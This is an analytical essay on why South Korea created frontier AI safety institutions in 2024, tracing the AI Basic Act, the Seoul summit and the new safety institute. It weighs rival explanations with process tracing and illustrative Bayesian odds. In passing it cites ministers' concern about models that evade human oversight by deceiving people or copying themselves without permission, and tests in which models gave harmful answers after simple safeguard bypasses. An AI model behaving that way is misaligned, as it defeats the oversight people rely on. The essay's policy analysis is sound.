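# Why South Korea built frontier AI safety institutions in 2024: testing four explanations

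## South Korean AI policy before the 2024 summit

South Korea governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the AI Basic Act, a general law that the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 and that took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act supports the AI industry, and the rest places duties on it. Article 32 requires operators of systems trained with very large computing power to assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents. In 2024, before the Act passed, the government co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, and opened an AI Safety Institute, a public body that studies and tests the risks of AI systems. Until then, Korean AI policy had mostly aimed to help Korean companies catch up with foreign ones.

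### Promoting an industry, 2019 to 2023

Wide public interest in AI dates from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, describe the shock as mostly a hopeful one, and policy followed the same mood. The main document of the period is the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the ministries published together in December 2019 under President Moon Jae-in. It has 100 tasks under nine strategies. The best-known targets are rankings and quantities for 2030:

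| Measure | At the time | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World rank in digital competitiveness | 10th | 3rd |
| Level of AI technology (United States = 100%) | 81.6% | 95% |
| World rank of the regulatory environment | 26th | top 5 |
| AI specialists trained each year | 300 | 10,000 |

The government funded inputs that companies lacked. It planned to spend 1.7 trillion won on data, networks and AI in 2020, about 50% more than in 2019. It set aside another trillion won over ten years for AI chips, hoping to build on Korea's 58% share of the world memory chip market. A new AI cluster in the city of Gwangju, with its own data centre, was to cost 394 billion won. Smaller companies could apply for vouchers to buy AI services, and universities and firms could borrow computing power through a public platform called the AI Hub.

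President Yoon Suk-yeol's government, which took office in 2022, continued this policy. That year it planned to invest $786 million in AI chip technology over five years and train 7,000 chip experts, according to Lee's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (2025). K-Cloud, a cloud-computing programme, followed in February 2023. Shin & Kim's *Policy and Law Report Vol.174* (2023) lists it as a core project of the national digital strategy.

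The 2019 strategy's slogan on regulation was "Approval first and Regulate later". The government wanted a "negative list" system, under which companies may do anything the law does not prohibit, instead of a "positive list" system, under which they may do only what the law names. Companies whose products conflicted with existing rules could ask for a temporary exemption, known as a regulatory sandbox. The plan focused on growth and gave safety only a few lines. The last of its nine strategies dealt with AI ethics and "dysfunction", and the outline for a framework law mentioned kill switches.

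The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) worked to build up the industry, paying for nearly half of the chip programme, and also wrote the guidance on how the industry should behave. It issued ethics standards in December 2020 and self-assessment checklists for companies in 2022, according to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a law firm's survey of AI bills and policy. The standards listed ten requirements and had no legal force. According to Park and colleagues, they differed from similar foreign guidance in openly aiming to foster the industry through self-regulation. The science ministry has kept both roles, and is listed as the ministry in charge in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's text of the Act (2026).

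Shin & Kim's lawyers attribute this order of priorities to officials' fear that, with the United States and China ahead, a regulation-first approach could threaten Korea's "AI sovereignty".

When an AI product did cause a public scandal, a different agency, the privacy regulator, acted. In December 2020 the start-up ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old student. It drew hundreds of thousands of users within a month, but ScatterLab withdrew it after complaints about discriminatory remarks and leaked personal data. In April 2021 the regulator fined the company for training the chatbot on people's private messages without proper consent. Park and colleagues call this the first time Korean authorities treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law. They say the scandal pushed the government to take trustworthy AI more seriously, but they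 found no basic shift away from self-regulation afterwards.

### How a bill becomes law

In South Korea, both the government and members of the Assembly can introduce bills, and a member needs only ten signatures to do so. The Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024 completed work on only about 30% of bills, according to Asia Economy's *'Flying Proposals' Rampant*. A new AI bill is therefore weak evidence that the Assembly was about to act.

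Each bill goes to the standing committee for its subject, which for AI is the committee on science, ICT and broadcasting. A subcommittee reviews the details. When several bills overlap, the committee can set them aside and propose one merged text. After the full committee approves a text, the Judiciary Committee checks its wording and its fit with other laws, and the plenary votes. The AI Basic Act took this route. DataGuidance's *South Korea* (2024) reports that the committee had merged 19 bills before the Judiciary Committee approved the text. Since a merged text can take clauses from any of the earlier bills, a clause may have been first proposed before the date of the merged text.

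All pending bills expire when the Assembly's four-year term ends. A member of the next Assembly may reintroduce the same text, but the bill starts from the beginning. Lee writes that the Assembly "debated and merged 19 bills over four years", counting from July 2020. This is a fair description of the debate but a misleading one of the legal text, because the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024 and the committee later that year merged only bills that members had introduced or reintroduced after that date.

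### The merged bill of February 2023

Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced two bills to promote AI in the autumn of 2019, but both lapsed in May 2020. The new Assembly received its first AI bill on 13 July 2020 and eight more by the end of 2021. These bills balanced promotion and regulation differently. Almost three-quarters of a July 2021 bill covered development and use, and developers were asked only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy. A November 2021 bill defined "high-risk AI" similarly to the European Union's draft AI Act, and set duties for companies and rights for users of such systems. A December 2022 bill combined an allow-first rule for AI in general with some duties in high-risk areas. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven bills into one.

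Sources differ on how far that text got. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry* (2023) says that the committee passed it on 14 February. SPC's *AI 규제법 도입에 따른 국제사회의 동향*, a Korean software association's report on AI regulation abroad, says that only the bill-review subcommittee did. SPC's version fits better with later events, because the text then made no progress for more than fifteen months.

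The legal scholar Sangchul Park (2024) describes the contents in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*. A company using AI in a "high-risk domain" had to tell users it was doing so and take measures to make the system trustworthy and safe. The domains included energy and drinking water, public health and medical devices, nuclear facilities, traffic, biometric analysis for police investigations, decisions by public agencies, and scoring or judging people in ways that affect their rights.

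Neither industry nor civil society liked the bill. Park and colleagues report that industry found the high-risk requirements too strict. Sangchul Park gives a broader version of this complaint, that the bill copied the European approach without recognizing that Korean technology firms could survive by innovating and didn't need legal barriers to protect them. He is a party to the dispute, having argued in a December 2023 newspaper column that the EU model was the wrong answer.

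Rights groups wanted the bill to follow Europe's approach more closely. APC, an international network of civil-society organisations, published the Korean groups' objections. The groups said the bill mainly promoted industry, kept the principle of "allow first, regulate later", and contained no obligations or penalties for providers and no remedies for people harmed. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, called in a July 2023 opinion for a wider high-risk category, rules that apply before a product reaches the market, human rights impact assessments and an independent regulator.

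Each camp was partly right. The bill did borrow the European idea of sorting AI by the risk of its use, but it imposed a much lighter burden than the EU Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before sale, with heavy fines for violations. APC's claim that the bill contained no obligations goes too far, given the duties Park describes, but its point about penalties and remedies is harder to answer. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also attributes the delay to concern about generative AI and deepfakes, which made legislators uneasy with a permit-first law.

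Both camps were arguing about AI in hospitals, hiring, policing and power stations. According to Park, a system's legal status under the bill depended on where it was used, regardless of how much computing went into training it.

### Frontier AI and the Bletchley summit

A separate discussion about the models themselves had begun abroad. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a hiring tool, which does one job, a general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and translate a contract, and its makers may not know everything it can do when they release it. Sangchul Park traces the idea of frontier safety to AI companies, beginning with a statement by Anthropic in March 2023. The worries include that models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and that humans could lose control of systems that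 act on their own.

A law about such models needs some way to pick them out, preferably before anyone has tested them. The common choice is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. For language models engineers estimate it roughly as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶, some seventeen times as much.

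In 2019 the Korean AI Hub gave each of 200 institutions 20 teraflops of computing power, or 20 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a single institution would have needed nearly 160,000 years to reach a total of 10²⁶ operations in training a model. The Hub was a sensible programme for a country that wanted many users of AI, but it had nothing to do with frontier AI.

A *safety institute* is a public body that tests advanced models and develops better ways to test them. Unlike a regulator, it cannot order companies to act. The British government opened the first in November 2023. *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (유, 노 and colleagues, 2024), a survey of foreign safety institutes for Korea's state software policy institute, reports that the British institute had around 100 staff by January 2024, about 30 of them technical experts. In May 2024 the British institute published tests of five unnamed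 language models. Some answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, but none could manage long tasks without supervision, and most gave harmful answers after simple tricks to bypass their safeguards. The American institute is part of the national standards agency and concentrates on technical standards, with a consortium of more than 200 organisations.

Britain announced its AI safety institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the first intergovernmental summit on the subject. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and South Korea, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They promised to cooperate on measures and tools for testing advanced AI but took on no legal obligations. The meeting started a series of summits, the next of which South Korea co-hosted, and led other countries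 to set up safety institutes. The United States announced one at Bletchley, and Japan opened one in February 2024.

Korean officials were ready for international diplomacy on AI. The country had chaired the expert group behind the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and in 2020 it was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, set up to put those principles into practice. In a foreword dated December 2023 to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2024), a guide to Korea's Digital Bill of Rights, science minister Lee Jong-ho looked forward to presenting that charter to the world at the coming "mini" AI safety summit. Park and colleagues suggest that this diplomacy was compatible with promoting AI at home because international texts on AI were mostly voluntary, so they put little pressure on Korea to change, and because the meetings gave it a chance to voice doubts about strict early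 rules.

This history is consistent with a summit declaration in Seoul but harder to reconcile with a binding duty for the most heavily trained models. In April 2024, weeks before the summit, the science ministry was launching a council to make Korea one of the top three AI powers, and Smart City Korea's *AI 일상화에 올해 7100억 원 투입* (2024) reported 710 billion won of spending that year to bring AI into daily life. The only merged AI bill was about to expire, and its high-risk duties were not based on training compute. Yet by the time the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) announced the passage of the AI Basic Act on 26 December, a little over seven months after the Seoul summit opened, South Korea had a summit declaration on AI safety, a working safety institute and a statutory duty for frontier models.

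## Four explanations and what each predicts

The explanations must account for four outcomes: the declaration, the institute, the AI Basic Act's duty for frontier models, and its rules for *high-impact AI*. The Act uses this term for AI in listed areas, such as health care or hiring, where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. These outcomes may have had different causes, and the reason South Korea acted in 2024 may differ from the reason it chose these measures.

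### Four outcomes

Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the summit pledges on 21 May 2024. Korea's agreement to co-host largely explains the date, but its wish to host still needs explaining. Eleven parties negotiated the content, so it is weak evidence of what Korea itself wanted. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes, and recognise that organisations building frontier AI have a particular responsibility. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), affirms the importance of working together on research. The declaration does not oblige any government to open an institute or regulate a model.

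The institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. The government evidently didn't need the Act to open it, so it had a good deal of control over the date. It could copy the design of the earlier institutes, which *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traces to the Bletchley summit.

CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act, ends its list of high-impact AI areas with student assessment and an open category that a presidential decree can fill. Nine months before Bletchley, many of the other areas were already in the merged bill that Park described. No summit can have been the source of those areas, though one could still have sped up their passage into law.

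Article 32, the frontier duty, passed in the same vote as the rest of the Act. Whatever explains why the Assembly approved the Act in December also explains when Article 32 passed, even if hardly anyone was voting for that article in particular. Its content needs a separate explanation, because the 2023 bill did not classify systems by training compute.

### Hosting and ambition

The *hosting explanation* starts from Korea's agreement to host the next summit. A host has a fixed date, a foreign audience and a need for something to announce, so officials look for measures they can finish in time. The former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans (2014), in *Why summits still matter*, argued that this need for "deliverables" often forces agreement on issues that would otherwise stay open, though he was defending summits in general and drew on three that had gone well. Climate conferences are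 a closer parallel. Hovi, Stankovic and Steinebach, in *Does Hosting a COP Summit Drive Climate Mitigation?*, write that hosts often announce emissions targets, climate laws or new ministries beforehand because others expect them to lead by example. They add that nobody has yet established whether these announcements lead to results such as lower emissions.

If hosting drove Korean policy, new measures should cluster around May 2024 and mostly be ones the executive can take alone. An institute fits that well, but a statute that the Assembly passed seven months later fits less well. Effort should also drop once France takes over as host, though the drop may be hard to see. Evans expects leaders to be embarrassed if they go back on a summit promise, so an institute might keep its name but lose its budget, which makes staff and money a better test than whether the institute still exists.

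The *ambition explanation* is that South Korea built safety institutions because its government wanted Korean frontier models and a place among the leading AI powers. A country that trains frontier models needs people who can test them, so the wish for Korean models should lead to technical staff, access to those models and a compute threshold they will soon reach. If the government mainly wanted recognition from the leading powers, it may have been content to match their institutions, and an institute with the right name and a seat at international meetings would be enough.

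If South Korea built these institutions out of ambition to catch up in AI, safety measures should appear in the same plans as money for chips and models, and should outlast the summit. But that ambition can just as easily produce no safety rules, since a government trying to catch up has good reason to spare its own developers. That was roughly Korean policy from 2019 on. Someone who favours this explanation has to say what changed in 2024, because the 2019 targets already reflected the ambition.

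### What companies might want

The *champions explanation* concerns Korea's large technology companies, which matter more than their counterparts in most countries. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Sangchul Park, 2026) reports that Naver had an estimated 63% of the domestic search market in 2025, against Google's 30%. Such companies could have helped bring about the Act in two quite different ways.

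South Korean AI companies may have wanted safety credentials. Customers and regulators abroad ask for proof that a company's AI is safe, and a national institute or a respected law could supply some of that proof. If this was the motive, we would expect the companies to have asked for these measures before the government announced them. We would also expect the rules to follow foreign standards closely enough that complying with them helps satisfy customers and regulators there.

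Domestic companies may instead have merely tolerated weak rules in exchange for a law that mostly supports their industry. If so, they should have welcomed the promotion clauses and complained about the duties, and the duties should be light. Park reports this mixture of support and concern from the domestic platforms, and the Act's largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. In January 2026 the government said that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. But that statement came a year after the vote and shows little about what companies expected in 2024. Tolerance also explains only why nobody powerful stopped the law, so someone else must have wanted it.

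### Copying and compulsion

The *foreign-pressure explanation* covers both emulation, where Korea copied other governments' rules, and coercion, where it gave in to their demands. Research on how policies spread between countries treats these as distinct. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* to a symposium on the subject lists four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) write that governments emulate a policy when their peers value it highly, when it brings legitimacy or when it has become the accepted response to a problem. According to *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011), coercion requires a powerful state or institution that threatens sanctions or promises aid.

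Competition for exports and investment largely overlaps with the champions explanation. Learning, in the sense of adopting what has worked elsewhere, was barely possible. When the Seoul summit met, the British institute was about six months old, and the EU's AI Act dates from the following month. Officials could study the designs, but there were hardly any results to judge them by.

If South Korea was emulating other governments, its texts should borrow terms and categories from older foreign ones. The rules could still be weak, since a government seeking legitimacy may copy the form of a law and leave out much of its force. Emulation should also weaken when the original loses prestige. Later events allow a test of this prediction. Park recounts that Canada's AI bill expired in January 2025 and that the European Commission proposed simplifying its own AI Act that November.

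If coercion explains the institutions, there should be evidence of a demand, a threat or an offer, and a matching concession. Some American pressure is on record, but it was mostly for lighter rules. In 2021 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the Korean government to be cautious about turning ethical principles into law. Park writes that Seoul weighed the views of American companies carefully because of the alliance and possible trade disputes. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called for Korea to stop using training compute as the trigger for the frontier duty. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* tells American companies to expect new compliance requirements as well as opportunities. Washington would be unlikely to describe a law it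 had demanded in this way. None of this amounts to a threat. If coercion did play a part, it more likely explains why duties were weak or softened than why they exist at all.

### The Assembly's calendar and public alarm

All four explanations leave out two domestic causes that could have set the date without any help from abroad.

One explanation is the Assembly's calendar. The old bills expired on 29 May 2024, so members of the new Assembly could reintroduce them and claim the credit. Park writes that members of the science committee wanted to move early and pass the first AI law, and that the science ministry's overriding goal was speed. This fits the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of "policy windows". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes the theory as saying that a policy gets its chance when separate streams briefly meet, and that elections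 are an obvious way for the political stream to shift. If the calendar was decisive, the Act should come early in the new term, reuse old text and show signs of haste. There are some signs of haste in Article 31, where two paragraphs impose overlapping duties to label AI-made content, which Park attributes to a drafting error. But the calendar can't explain why the safety institute opened before the Assembly voted on the Act.

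The other explanation is public alarm about generative AI and deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video). *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* uses the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that expose a problem and can lead to new policy. Park adds that scandals can be expected to lead to laws in South Korea because the public and the media tend to condemn the government if something shocking happens and no punitive law is in place.

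Alarm of this kind should produce labels, penalties for people who make deepfakes, and help for victims. The labelling duty only partly fits, because the Act does not apply to end users, who according to Park make most deepfakes. A duty that depends on training compute is a poor way to address deepfakes. Alarm also does not always speed up legislation. The scandal over the chatbot Lee Luda ended in a fine under existing law, and unease about deepfakes may have helped stall the 2023 bill.

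Park emphasizes another motive, the science ministry's wish to extend its authority to AI, in which every other ministry also had an interest. He is a party to the dispute, advised the ministry in 2021, and later joined the presidential council that called for amendments to the Act. His argument may well explain why one law covers every industry. But the ministry had been seeking an AI law since about 2020, so this motive cannot by itself explain the 2024 timing.

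The table sets out what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Strength | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Bunched around May 2024 | Close to the summit texts | Visible measures with little legal force | Effort drops under the next host |
| Champions: credentials | After companies ask | Matches foreign standards | Strict enough to convince buyers abroad | Lasts while exports matter |
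| Champions: tolerance | No particular date | Wide exceptions, details left for later | Light for Korean companies | Companies seek further relief |
| Ambition | Alongside spending on chips and models | About frontier models | Real capacity to test them | Outlasts the summit and changes of government |
| Emulation | After a foreign model appears | Borrowed terms and categories | May be weaker than the original | Weakens if the original loses prestige |
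| Coercion | After a foreign demand | Matches the demand | Enough to avoid the penalty | Lasts as long as the threat |
| Assembly calendar | Early in the new term, for the Act only | Reused from older bills | Whatever the parties can agree on | Amendments soon follow |
| Public alarm | Soon after a scandal | About deepfakes and labels | Penalties | Fades with public attention |

### Process tracing

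Many facts fit more than one explanation. An institute opening in late 2024, for example, is consistent with hosting, ambition and emulation. *Process tracing* is a method for such situations that involves judging causes from the steps within a single case: who proposed what, in what order, in what words and for what stated reasons.

Political scientists use the term *hoop test* for a test that an explanation must pass to remain plausible, although passing doesn't show that it is right. For example, if the science ministry had committed itself to a safety institute before anyone proposed a summit in Seoul, hosting the summit could not explain that decision. A *smoking gun* is evidence that only one explanation would produce, such as the minutes of a meeting at which a minister told officials to find something to announce in May. Finding those minutes would nearly settle the matter, but failing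 to find them would mean little, since governments seldom publish such records.

Emulation passes a hoop test only if the foreign text is older than the Korean one, and a foreign drafting mistake repeated in the Korean text would be a smoking gun. Real evidence tends to fall between the two. The enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details, sets the threshold for the frontier duty at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 order. The order came first, so emulation passes the hoop test. But people who choose a threshold independently also favour round powers of ten, so the match could be a coincidence. The political scientist James Mahoney notes that where there is considerable doubt, hoop tests and smoking guns both become "straw in the wind" tests, which favour one explanation without settling the question.

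Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop these labels altogether, because evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree. They use Bayes' rule, which for two competing explanations H and R and a piece of evidence E reads:

odds of H against R after E = odds before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if R is true)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at odds of 1 to 1 between the hosting explanation and a rival in which the government wanted an institute for reasons of its own. Suppose also that there was an 80% chance the government would announce the institute at the summit if hosting was the cause, and a 20% chance if it was not. An announcement at the summit is then four times as likely under the hosting explanation, so the odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% probability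 that hosting was the cause.

The 20% is doubtful because it assumes that a government with its own reasons for an institute would announce it on any ordinary day, and ministers like to save finished plans for big occasions. Plans are often ready beforehand because attention tends to move on before anyone can work out a policy from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Evans recounts how China used a 2014 summit in Beijing to launch a regional investment bank and a $40 billion Silk Road fund, projects too large to have been thought up for the meeting. If Korean ministers were likewise holding a finished plan, the probability of a summit announcement under the rival explanation might be 60%. The ratio would then fall to 80/60, or about 1.3, and the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.

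Both calculations use the same announcement and differ only in the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman use a murder case to show why the rival matters. A suspect's glove at the scene counts heavily against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. They therefore want researchers to test an explanation against specific rivals, rather than against the bare claim that it is false.

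They also measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels, and a ratio of 1.3 is little more than 1 decibel, which is about the smallest difference that the statistician I. J. Good thought people could judge reliably. Reaching 30 decibels would take five independent clues as strong as the first version of the summit announcement.

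A summit can help officials carry out a plan they already had. According to The Strategist's *Fulfilling the promise of international summits*, before the 1978 G7 summit a small group of German officials wanted to stimulate the economy, but the central bank and the finance ministry were opposed. The negotiations gave the group an opening and probably enabled them to win a modest stimulus. Something similar could be true of a Korean institute, in which case hosting a summit would explain when it was created, but another cause would explain what it was created to do.

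Officials' statements need the same treatment. Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that a particular person made a statement as evidence, and ask how likely that person was to make it under each explanation. In early May 2024, science minister Lee Jong-ho warned that the AI law would miss its chance if it did not pass that month. His warning fits the hosting and calendar explanations equally well, because the summit was about two weeks away and the Assembly's term had about three weeks left.

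The clues' likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the clues are independent. Two independent clues, each with a ratio of 4, would turn even odds into 16 to 1. But if one is a ministry's press release and the other is a newspaper story based on it, the story adds almost no evidence.

### The limits of a single case

Fairfield and Charman concede that any numbers assigned to such evidence are partly arbitrary. The arithmetic can still help locate a disagreement, since two people who argue about the summit announcement may really disagree about how often ministers hold plans back to announce at summits. But it works best when explanations are mutually exclusive, and these four are not. Fairfield and Charman's remedy is to state each combination as a separate hypothesis. One is that hosting the summit determined the date and emulation determined the text, and another is that hosting determined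 both.

Some problems remain however carefully we weigh the evidence. Within a few months in 2024, South Korea co-hosted a summit, seated a new Assembly and began a campaign to become one of the top three AI powers, and the EU adopted its AI Act. We can't observe what South Korea would have done that year without the summit. If two causes were each sufficient, the record may look much the same as if only one had been at work. Where officials made the key decisions in private conversations, a gap in the public record may reflect only what they chose to publish.

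Even a firm answer about Korea would not show how hosting affects governments in general. Hovi and colleagues study this question for climate summits by comparing hosts with similar countries that did not host, using data from 1995 to 2024. Far fewer countries have hosted an AI summit, so researchers can use other countries' records to check an explanation of the Korean case but cannot yet reliably estimate the average effect of hosting.

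## The order of events, 2023 to January 2025

The government and the National Assembly acted on separate timetables. Ministers could open an institute or set up a committee on their own authority, but a law needed a majority in the Assembly. The table shows the main dates side by side.

| Date | Government and summit | National Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2020 | | First AI bill of the 2020–2024 Assembly |
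| 1 November 2023 | Britain names South Korea as the next host | |
| 7 November 2023 | Science minister promises to study the idea of an institute | |
| 25 April 2024 | AI-Semiconductor Initiative, with no mention of an institute | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit; president and minister announce an institute | |
| 29 May 2024 | | Term ends and the AI bills expire |
| 24 September 2024 | | Public hearing on the new AI bills |
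| 26 September 2024 | First meeting of the National AI Committee | 83 other bills pass |
| 18 October 2024 | Plan for the institute | |
| 12–13 November 2024 | Appointment of the institute's director (12th) | Agreement between the two main parties (13th) |
| 21–26 November 2024 | | Approval by subcommittee (21st) and committee (26th) |
| 27 November 2024 | Institute opens | |
| 3 December 2024 | President Yoon declares martial law | |
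| 17 December 2024 | | Approval by the Judiciary Committee |
| 26 December 2024 | | AI Basic Act passes |
| 21 January 2025 | Promulgation of the Act | |

### How South Korea became a host

Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, announced in her opening remarks at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023 that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France the one after it in a year (The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits*, 2023). Since she said this at the opening, the two governments must have agreed on it before the discussions began.

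Officials at first planned a small event. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release of 8 November, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), describes a "mini virtual summit", a teleconference to review progress since Bletchley and prepare the agenda for France. By April 2024 the plan was for two days, with a video session for leaders and a meeting of ministers in Seoul, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. South Korea also held an AI Global Forum at the same time and place. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the forum as technically a second conference, though with mostly the same participants. The summit's title no longer included "safety", and the hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals.

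Hosts of bigger events need more to announce, so this growth would have added to any pressure that hosting put on Korean officials. According to the ministry's release, the Korean delegation at Bletchley told other governments that it favoured minimal regulation, so as not to hold back the industry, and asked them to support Busan's bid for the 2030 World Expo. South Korea therefore agreed to host a safety summit while its officials were still arguing for light rules, which is the order of events the hosting explanation requires.

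### What the summit texts committed South Korea to

The leaders met by video on 21 May 2024 and adopted the Seoul Declaration, with the Statement of Intent on safety research as its annex. The next day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and an EU representative adopted a longer Ministerial Statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains all three texts. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Ministerial Statement.

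The declaration left governments a wide choice, even on whether to create an institute. In the text that the UK Government published, the leaders support research programmes and supervisory bodies as well as safety institutes. South Korea could have satisfied the declaration with a research programme it had already planned.

In the annex, the leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. They listed steps the work "may include", such as sharing information about models, building tests together and monitoring harms and safety incidents. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a stronger headline, in which leaders "agree to launch" the first network of safety institutes. The UK government's text of the annex contains no such agreement, no date and no list of members. Even so, the network met in San Francisco six months later,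 which gave the Korean institute a second international date to prepare for.

The ministers' strongest statements were about frontier AI. They recognised their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries and in promoting credible outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. They singled out models that could meaningfully help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

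The sentence about frameworks is the closest the summit came to calling for something like Article 32, but a framework can be voluntary, and ministers from twenty-six other countries endorsed the same words. The statement could have encouraged Korean officials to consider a frontier duty. However, the criteria the ministers suggested for judging a model include its capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, but not training compute, which the Act uses as its trigger.

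The Ministerial Statement reflects one Korean industrial priority, low-power AI chips. Science minister Lee Jong-ho had stressed the need for them at Bletchley, and in April 2024 the Korean government made world leadership in such chips a national goal. In a passage on energy and the environment, the ministers in Seoul encouraged companies to use "low-power AI chips", a phrase that probably came from South Korea.

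Firms from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the leaders only "note" in the declaration. These commitments were voluntary and placed no duty on the Korean state. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024), the state software policy institute's survey of safety institutes abroad, reports that fourteen Korean and foreign companies also signed a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge. They promised to keep investing in advanced AI, to support smaller firms and to take account of feedback from AI safety institutes, though South Korea had no such institute at the time.

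### The search for an earlier plan

The summit announcement's value as evidence depends on whether ministers had already decided to open an institute. The earliest Korean reference to one is from 7 November 2023, six days after Donelan's speech. At a briefing on the results of Bletchley, Lee said that the ministry would consider creating a safety research institute and a framework for testing AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. This committed him only to studying the idea. The English press release of the next day promised "careful deliberation" and described both ideas as new topics that had come out of the summit, where Britain and the United States had announced their institutes.

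Three months later, on 13 February 2024, the science ministry announced its plans for the year. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces 2024 Work Plan* lists 58 billion won for next-generation AI and 9 billion won for AI research hubs in Korea and the United States, but no safety institute. A newspaper summary of a long plan can easily leave out a small item, so this is weak evidence that the plan did not include one.

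The AI-Semiconductor Initiative of 25 April is more useful, because it is the plan itself and came out less than four weeks before the summit. The Korean ministries' joint *AI-반도체 이니셔티브* (2024) lists "AI safety" as one of nine technology projects. Researchers were to work from 2025 on explaining the results of AI models, detecting deepfakes, removing bias, and developing "alignment" techniques, which the ministries described as letting people control and adjust highly autonomous AI. A chapter on AI ethics and norms covers the summit and the AI Basic Act. The ministries hoped that governments and companies would agree in Seoul on at least minimum measures to make AI safe.

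The Initiative lists many new organisations, including an AI research hub, an AI chip centre in the western United States, a laboratory for training chip specialists and a National AI Committee under the president, due in June. A table at the back gives the starting year and ministry for each task. Neither the chapters nor the table includes a safety institute.

None of these documents contains a plan for an institute. Budget papers or ministers' other speeches from the same months could contain one, so an earlier decision is still possible, but the lack of a plan in the April document makes it less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ministries that had already decided to open an institute would have left it out of the Initiative 40% of the time, mainly to save the news for the summit, and that ministries that had not yet decided would have left it out 95% of the time. The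 likelihood ratio is then 95/40, or about 2.4 (nearly 4 decibels). Someone who began at even odds would end up about 70% confident that there was no decision by late April.

The 40% estimate is open to dispute because ministers like to save news for summits. If the figure were much higher, the gap would be almost no evidence. But the government announced the National AI Committee well ahead of time, and the president marked its launch with a good deal of ceremony in September.

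President Yoon announced the institute in his opening speech to the leaders on 21 May. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) welcomed the British and American institutes, then said that South Korea "also plans to launch" one as part of a global network. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reports that Lee unveiled the plan at a press briefing on 22 May, and other accounts also use that date. Lee added the location, which was the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body headquartered in Daejeon.

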